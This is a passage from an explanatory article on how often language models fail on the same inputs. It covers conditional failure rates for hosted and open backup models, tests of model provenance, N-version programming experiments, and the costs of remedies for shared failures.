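The firms do worse with a shared estimate, however. When many firms make separate estimates, a strong applicant needs only one high score, and strong applicants are the most likely to get one. As long as very large errors are rare enough, the firms together hire almost exactly the best people. With one shared estimate, a strong applicant who gets an unlucky score is rejected everywhere. Some applicants therefore face a trade-off between a better chance of their favourite job and a better chance of any job.

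Kim and colleagues tested these predictions in simulated markets where 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. Applicants got the firms they liked best when all firms used one model. Applying widely also helped less in that case. Applying to all 30 firms made someone about twice as likely to be hired as applying to one, compared with seven times as likely under random rankings.

Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same model. They did best with the latest model from each company. Those models' decisions were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy mattered more than the lost variety.

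This reply works for jobs, university places and anything else in fixed supply, but not for most uses of a backup model. If a clinic gets a wrong answer about a drug, no other clinic gets a better answer as a result. Peng and Garg also say their results don't address the concern that monoculture could spread racial or socioeconomic bias.

### The chance that the backup fails too

For someone with a hosted model and an open backup, the most useful quantity is the probability that the open model fails on an input, given that the hosted model has failed on it:

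conditional failure = (inputs on which both fail) ÷ (inputs on which the hosted model fails)

It can be calculated from the two error rates and the correlation ρ between the models' errors. If both models have the same error rate p, the formula is simple:

conditional failure = p + ρ × (1 − p)

If both models have an error rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the open model fails on 46% of the questions that the hosted model gets wrong. During an outage of the hosted service, the open model would fail on only 10% of questions.

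Engineers use a similar quantity, called the beta factor, for safety equipment with duplicate parts. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) defines its pairwise form as the share of one part's failures caused by events that also disable a given second part. Unlike the conditional failure rate, the beta factor excludes failures that coincide by chance. If two models each err on 10% of questions, always miss the same 5%, and otherwise err independently, the beta factor is 50% and the conditional failure rate is about 53%.

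When one model is more accurate than the other, it matters which one is the backup. Gorbett and colleagues give an example with error rates of 5% and 10%. Both models fail on 0.5% of inputs if their errors are independent, but could fail together on as many as 5%. Suppose the hosted model has the lower error rate. An open backup would then fail on 10% of the hosted model's errors if errors were independent, and on all of them if its errors included all of the hosted model's. If the hosted model were the backup instead, it would fail on at most half of the open model's errors.

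An open backup model is unlikely to fail on every task that the hosted model fails on, but a weaker backup could share more of those failures than a user expects. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones on long tasks. If most failures happen because the tasks are hard, the older or weaker model will usually fail where the stronger one does.

### Few direct measurements

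Half of the respondents to Mozilla's developer survey used both open and closed models. But researchers rarely publish conditional failure rates (how often one model fails when the other does) for a hosted model and an open one. Most report overall accuracy or an average correlation across all pairs of models.

Kohli reports error rates and some individual correlations for a group of four hosted and five open-weight models, which is enough to calculate a few conditional rates. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose. For questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong, the results are:

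| Backup for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Error rate on all questions | Error rate when Gemini is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (open-weight) | 33% | 44% |
| GPT-4o (hosted) | 35% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (hosted) | 32% | 72% |

The open model was clearly the best backup of the three, even though all three were about equally accurate. But Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest correlation of all 36 pairs, so this result is close to the best case. For a pair with average accuracy and average correlation, the conditional failure rate would be about 59%.

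Of the three most correlated pairs, two were pairs of hosted models and the third was a pair of open models, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. This hints that switching between hosted and open models helps, but three pairs are too few to establish it. Many of the questions were ambiguous, and a model was counted as wrong if it gave an answer that only a minority of the annotators chose.

*FinGREAT* (2026) tested 44 models on choosing which of 11 financial relationships a passage supported, using 483 passages from company filings. Two leading hosted models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each got 35 passages wrong, 27 of them the same. When one failed, the other also failed 77% of the time, compared with about 7% if their errors were independent, so a user would have gained little by switching between them.

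Two open models from different families shared almost as many errors as two from the same family. Of the 77 passages that Qwen3.6-27B got wrong, another Qwen model also got 60 (78%) wrong, and Google's Gemma 4 12B got 58 (75%) wrong. Some of the overlap may come from ambiguous passages, and these comparisons don't pair a hosted model with an open one. But there were only two passages that all 44 models got wrong, so a user who knew which model to ask could have corrected almost any error.

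*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares hosted and open models at finding known errors in mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra found 555 errors, or 77.4%, while six open models together found 526. Astra therefore missed about 162 errors, and the open models together missed about 191. These totals don't show how many of the errors Astra missed were found by the open models, which could be anywhere from none to all. If the misses were independent, the open models would have found about 73% of them. Someone with the models' answers to each question could settle this by counting the errors that both Astra and the open models missed.

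*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) compared 21 closed and 16 open models on a graduate economics exam. The two groups had similar accuracy, 51.7% and 53.0%. Red herrings in the questions misled both groups, with no reliable difference between them. This is evidence of a shared type of weakness, though similar averages don't show that the models failed on the same questions.

### The case for open models as a source of variety

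Advocates of open models argue that wider access leads to more variety. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) claims that open models reduce the harms of monoculture because people can adapt them more freely, and that broad access reduces market concentration. The company that hosts a model decides when to change it and for whom, whereas thousands of operators can make those decisions separately for an open model. Some will keep an old version while others fine-tune a new one.

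This argument is right about what operators can do, but it's less clear how much variety they produce. Operators who run the same unmodified download add no variety in judgement, however many there are. Those who fine-tune it add some, but the results depend on their data, and most new derivatives in early 2026 came from one model family.

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) adds that open models give users more control and are easier to audit. Outsiders can examine the weights for hidden restrictions, badly learned tokens and other faults that are hard to find through a hosted service. Users can then learn when not to rely on the models that share a fault, though those models will still fail in the same way. The organisation acknowledges that weights alone aren't enough. If the developer doesn't share the data and code, its decisions become defaults for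 everyone who builds on the model. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, so a few developers set many of those defaults.

Advocates' best argument for open models is that they free users from one company's decisions. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes about a Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech models and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. "None of them asked permission," he writes, and none could have rented what they built. These projects can continue even if a company that hosts models changes its prices or leaves the market. They may also add real variety, because they serve needs that large developers have neglected.

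### The case against

Sceptics think open models lose much of this benefit when they share a base model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that when many applications are built on a few base models, they all inherit those models' biases and weaknesses, which causes correlated failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about relying on a few models of any kind, and adds that models developed separately may still share vulnerabilities.

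The case that open models also share failures is strongest for attacks. An attacker with the published weights can make unlimited attempts to find a weakness, then exploit it wherever operators run the same model. Related models may also be vulnerable, and a few attacks can be enough to break a whole pool of models. A hosted service, by contrast, can watch for suspicious requests and block a new attack for all its users within hours.

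A host that can quickly fix a fault for all its users can also introduce one just as quickly, while a bad update to an open model spreads only as fast as operators install it. Operators who update slowly are therefore less exposed to new faults, but they remain exposed to known ones for longer.

A hosted service could also offer variety. Hedden and Raghavan agree that many different algorithms provide more information than one algorithm of similar quality. But they show that a single decision-maker can combine those algorithms into an ensemble that does at least as well as using them separately, and often better. A company could query several unrelated models and give every user the combined answer, which might reduce errors more than each user picking one open model. All users would still lose access at once if the company's service went down, and the ensemble would still need models that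 fail differently.

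## How to choose models that fail differently

Suppose an organisation's main model gets 10% of questions wrong, and the organisation is choosing between two backups. Backup A gets 8% of all questions wrong, but 60% of the ones the main model gets wrong. Backup B gets 12% of all questions wrong, but only 30% of the ones the main model gets wrong.

| Per 1,000 questions | Backup A | Backup B |
|---|---|---|
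| Backup wrong | 80 | 120 |
| Both models wrong | 60 | 30 |
| Main model wrong, backup right | 40 | 70 |
| Main model right, backup wrong | 20 | 90 |

The main model and backup A both fail on 6% of questions, while the main model and backup B both fail on 3%. B is therefore better for catching the main model's mistakes, even though it is less accurate than A. A is better for covering an outage, when only the backup's own error rate matters.

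The extra variety also means more questions to review. If a person reviews every question on which exactly one of the two models is right, B exposes 70 of the main model's mistakes per 1,000 questions, and A exposes 40. But B also sends the reviewer 90 questions that the main model answered correctly, compared with 20 for A. A model like B would also be unusual, because its errors have a correlation of 0.18 with the main model's, while the averages for models from different families ranged from 0.26 to 0.39.

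The organisation can learn this only by testing the models on questions with known answers. To get the 60% and 30% figures, it only needs to run the backups on the questions the main model got wrong. A test of 1,000 questions yields about 100 mistakes, enough to measure each figure to within about ten percentage points. A test of 100 questions yields about ten mistakes, too few to tell A from B reliably. With dozens of candidates or few checked answers, it helps to shorten the list first, and the models' lineage is an obvious first criterion.

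### What developers declare

The base_model tag and the model card, which is the developer's description of a model, are easy to check and can list a teacher model or dataset that no test would find. But the developer decides what to include, so the lack of a listed parent model is not evidence of a separate origin.

Comparing files directly doesn't help much. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can identify an exact copy of a model, but *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) points out that any change to the weights breaks the match. Developers must insert watermarks before release, so watermarks can't help with the many models that never had one.

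### Tests on the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test, without help from the developers, whether two models share weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit calculates one number from the layer's input. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's output, so their order is arbitrary. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 1 in one model is no more likely to resemble unit 1 in the other than to resemble any other unit there. A fine-tune, however, normally keeps its parent's order.

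The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks how closely the two orders match. A random pairing of only ten units would match perfectly about once in 3.6 million tries, so chance can't realistically explain a close match across thousands of units.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the architecture of Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor, Llama 2. Among larger models, the test confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2 70B. It found no sign that Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B derives from Llama 2 70B.

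Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units. A second version uses two sets of weights in each layer that must be shuffled the same way to preserve the model's output. It matches the two models' units once with each set and checks whether the two matchings agree. It lacks the first version's exact statistical guarantee, but it gave almost no probability of independence to any related pair tested, and it works across architectures. Meta made the smaller Llama 3.2 3B starting from some of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues used the second version to identify which ones.

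For someone choosing a backup, the main limitation of these tests is that they count two models as independent if they were trained from different random starts. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models this way on the same dataset, and the tests correctly found no shared weights. The tests would also treat a student as independent of its teacher if the two had separate starts. Two models that pass could therefore have the same gaps in their training text and the same teacher.

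Other ways of comparing weights can be misleading. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) tested whether existing methods could recognise a model's true descendants after more training, and found that the methods largely tracked the kind of text the models had trained on, not their ancestry. *Training Leaves Traces* also warns that similar weights don't by themselves prove that one model inherited them from another.

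*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) argues that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derives from Qwen2.5 14B, citing an average correlation of 0.927 between statistics calculated from their attention weights. That is well above the usual similarity between models, but a correlation alone is weak ground for an accusation of copying. The resemblance is still reason enough for a user choosing a backup to check whether the two models make the same mistakes.

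### Tests on outputs alone

Tests that compare weights don't work for hosted models, whose weights are private. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only the models' outputs. The researchers give the suspected parent and the suspected derivative the same random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and count how often both produce the same next token. They also compare the suspected derivative with control models that are not its parent. If the suspected derivative agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control, they conclude that it is a derivative.

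Nikolić and colleagues tested this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of the parents they identified were correct, and they found 80 to 90% of the true parent-child pairs. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so accuracy could differ for larger models. The researchers also didn't test the method against developers who deliberately disguise a model's outputs.

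Testing with more prompts identified more of the true parents but also more models that were merely similar. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, the share of correct identifications fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on a more varied set. Two medical models may agree because both know medicine, and comparing them with general-purpose controls won't reveal that.

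Models trained on similar data can also trigger a false alarm. This error is serious in a licensing dispute but matters less to someone choosing a backup, who has reason to be wary of two models that behave alike, whatever the cause.

Later work addresses other weaknesses. *Stemma* (2026) sorts responses into a limited set of decisions before comparing them, because a model's exact responses can change with its instructions or with further training. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of likely source models instead of a single parent, which could be useful for merged models. The user chooses how confident to be that the set contains every true source.

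None of these methods is designed to show which web pages two models were both trained on. For that, Ghanem suggests that developers disclose how much their datasets overlap, or that researchers plant distinctive text in public sources and check which models have learned it.

### Choosing by how differently models write

A user can also measure how similar two models are now, without tracing their ancestry. Tieman and Markou do this with ordinary file compression. A compression program saves space by exploiting patterns, so two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately.

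They started with the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, with repeated answers to each prompt. For two answers x and y, let C be the size after compression and xy the two answers joined together. Then:

compression distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ (the larger of C(x) and C(y))

Suppose the two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 600 bytes together, the distance is (600 − 400) ÷ 500, or 0.4. If they compress to 850 bytes together, it is 0.9.

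This distance also depends on the answers' length and on which characters they contain. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the characters (strictly, the bytes) of every answer 20 times and measured the distances again. Shuffling keeps the length and the mix of characters but destroys their order. For each prompt, they used the shuffled distances to predict the real ones across all 703 pairs of models, then subtracted each prediction from the real distance. A pair's score is the average of these differences over the 100 prompts. A positive score means the two models organise their text more differently than length and characters would predict.

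The correction was essential because pairs with a greater compression distance shared fewer wrong answers with it but slightly more without it.

To choose groups of five, Tieman and Markou compared each model's pattern of scores against all 38 models. From this they calculated an effective number of different models, which runs from 1 for five near-copies to 5 for five very different ones. They ranked all 501,942 possible groups, took the top 200, and compared these with randomly chosen groups of similar accuracy on ten benchmarks.

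In a majority vote, where a group answers only if at least three models agree, the selected groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the others. Selection therefore removed about one wrong answer in ten (95% interval 0.35 to 2.17 fewer per 100 questions). The selected groups also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 per 100 questions compared with 71.6. When four models had to agree, the selected groups answered fewer questions but were no more accurate on the ones they answered.

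That gain is much smaller than the difference between backups A and B, partly because the 38 models didn't vary much. The result also depends on the compressor and was weaker with two common ones, gzip and bzip2. Still, the method needs no answer key and works on hosted models, so it is a sensible way to draw up a shortlist. A user who has enough questions with checked answers should trust the measured joint failures over the score.

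### What happened when programmers tried this

Engineers tried to build software with independent failures long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on about three inputs in a million.

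In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

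Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But the programs failed together substantially more often than independent programs would have, and on some inputs eight failed at once. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which may explain the shared failures.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can establish independence when failures have to be extremely rare. To be 95% confident that two programs fail together on fewer than one input in a million, a tester needs about three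 million inputs without a joint failure.

In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI-written programs and the original specification (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million further inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The program had to find the smallest circle containing three points, and an especially common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

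Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a vote of three. But more than half of the single-version average came from one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and which two better ones could outvote. Voting couldn't fix the fault that many versions shared. If 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs, any three that included two of those 18 would fail there too, and the average for a vote of three would be almost exactly 131.

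Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. After discarding programs that failed a few basic tests, the researchers compared the benefit of voting with the benefit that independent failures would have brought:

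share of the possible gain = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) ÷ (reliability expected with independent failures − average reliability of its members)

On average, a single program solved a problem completely 88% of the time. A vote of three programs raised this to 90%, and a vote of five to 91%. Those gains were 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently, in which case a vote of five would have reached roughly 95%.

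| What varied among the five programs | Share of the possible gain when it was the same | Share when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most and changing the prompt hardly helped, so rewording the prompt is a poor substitute for adding a second model. The choice of models also mattered a great deal. A vote of five using OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures were the least alike, achieved 69% of the possible gain.

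Even so, no combination beat the best single model. Gpt-oss alone solved 98% of the problems for which its programs passed the basic tests, while the most reliable pairing, with GPT-4.1 mini, solved 97%. Anyone planning a vote should first check whether the best model does better alone. The calculated gain treats all tests of a program as equally hard, so part of the shortfall probably comes from difficult tests, and choosing models from different lineages would not fix that.

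Two versions can also be used to detect disagreement, without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. Similarly, an organisation with two language models can withhold the answer or ask a person when the models disagree. This avoids having to decide which model is right, but it can't catch wrong answers that both models give.

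### When retraining helps and when only new data does

If no existing model is different enough, a developer could train one. Cohen and colleagues worked out when this would help. Their theorems cover yes-or-no classification, so they are only a guide for language models.

Retraining with a new random start can't fix errors caused by missing examples. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, fixing those errors requires collecting more data. The amount grows with the logarithm of the reliability required. If a group makes up one in 10,000 of the population, each tenfold cut in the chance of missing it entirely takes about 23,000 more examples.

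Retraining does work under a condition called pointwise replicability. It means that if the random choices in training stay the same, a different sample usually leads to the same answer on a given case. Mistakes then come mostly from unlucky random choices, and new choices give the next model a fresh chance. Let q be the chance that one model errs on the case, and ρ the chance that two samples lead to different answers. For most samples, the chance that all k models err is then at most:

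(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 10% and ρ at 1%, three models fail together at most 2.7% of the time for at least 90% of samples. Three models trained on separate samples would fail together only 0.1% of the time. Replicability also requires a lot of data, because the amount needed grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 10,000 in this example. For a handful of models, giving each its own sample takes less data.

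A developer with a fixed amount of data could train two models on separate halves of it. Cohen and colleagues show that, in some settings, this gives a better guarantee against joint failure than training one model on all the data and using it twice. But each half-trained model may be less accurate on its own. Few developers would accept that for a language model that has to compete on accuracy, although a public funder interested in backups might.

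### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Shared ingredient it removes | Who pays, and how |
|---|---|---|
| A separately pretrained public model | Base weights, and some training text if the developer chooses different sources | A funder pays for pretraining, and users may have to accept lower accuracy |
| Published training data | None directly, but users can look for overlaps and gaps | The developer gives up secrecy and may face legal claims over the text |
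| Lineage disclosure | None directly, but users can avoid a shared base or teacher | The developer does some paperwork and may reveal sources it would rather hide |
| A check that isn't a language model | Weights, training text and teachers, for the questions it covers | The user builds and maintains a check for each kind of task |

Separate pretraining is the most expensive of these. The base of the larger Olmo 3 model cost about $2.3 million in computing, not counting staff and failed experiments. That is a lot for one organisation that wants a backup, but modest for a public body if thousands of organisations can use the result. Most users don't need to pay it, because separately pretrained models already exist. They still have to test one, perhaps fine-tune it, and check which teacher models were used to train it.

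Publishing the data makes that checking much easier, but it can also make models more alike. A good public dataset saves other developers work, so they train on it too, and their models come to share its gaps. Publishing data is therefore a more reliable way to help users choose among existing models than to make new models different.

Disclosing a model's lineage probably offers the most benefit for the effort, because the developer already knows most of what it would have to write down. A useful record would list the base model, the teacher models, and the models that filtered or graded the training data. Outsiders could use Zhu and colleagues' tests to check the claim about weights, but they would have to take much of the rest on trust, and developers who used a teacher without permission have a reason to leave it out.

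Ghanem argues that changing vendors alone leaves much of the problem in place, because competing vendors usually train on overlapping data. A calculator, a compiler or a formal proof doesn't learn from that data, so it shouldn't share a model's misconceptions. Such a check can even fail alongside the model less often than an independent source would. Suppose a model gets 20% of arithmetic questions wrong and no factual ones, and a second source does the reverse. On an even mix, each is wrong 10% of the time, but they are never wrong together, whereas independent sources with the same error rates would both be wrong 1% of the time.

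Programs that check model output can catch only some errors. A program can catch an invented software package name by checking whether the package exists, but it will approve the name if an attacker has already registered it. A proof can establish that code meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. For many questions, such as whether a summary is fair, no program exists to check the answer.

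A person can cover some of those questions, but at a much higher cost per answer. Ghanem points out that someone who reads the model's answer before forming a view is no longer independent of it. In the most important cases, the reviewer should therefore answer the question before seeing the model's answer.
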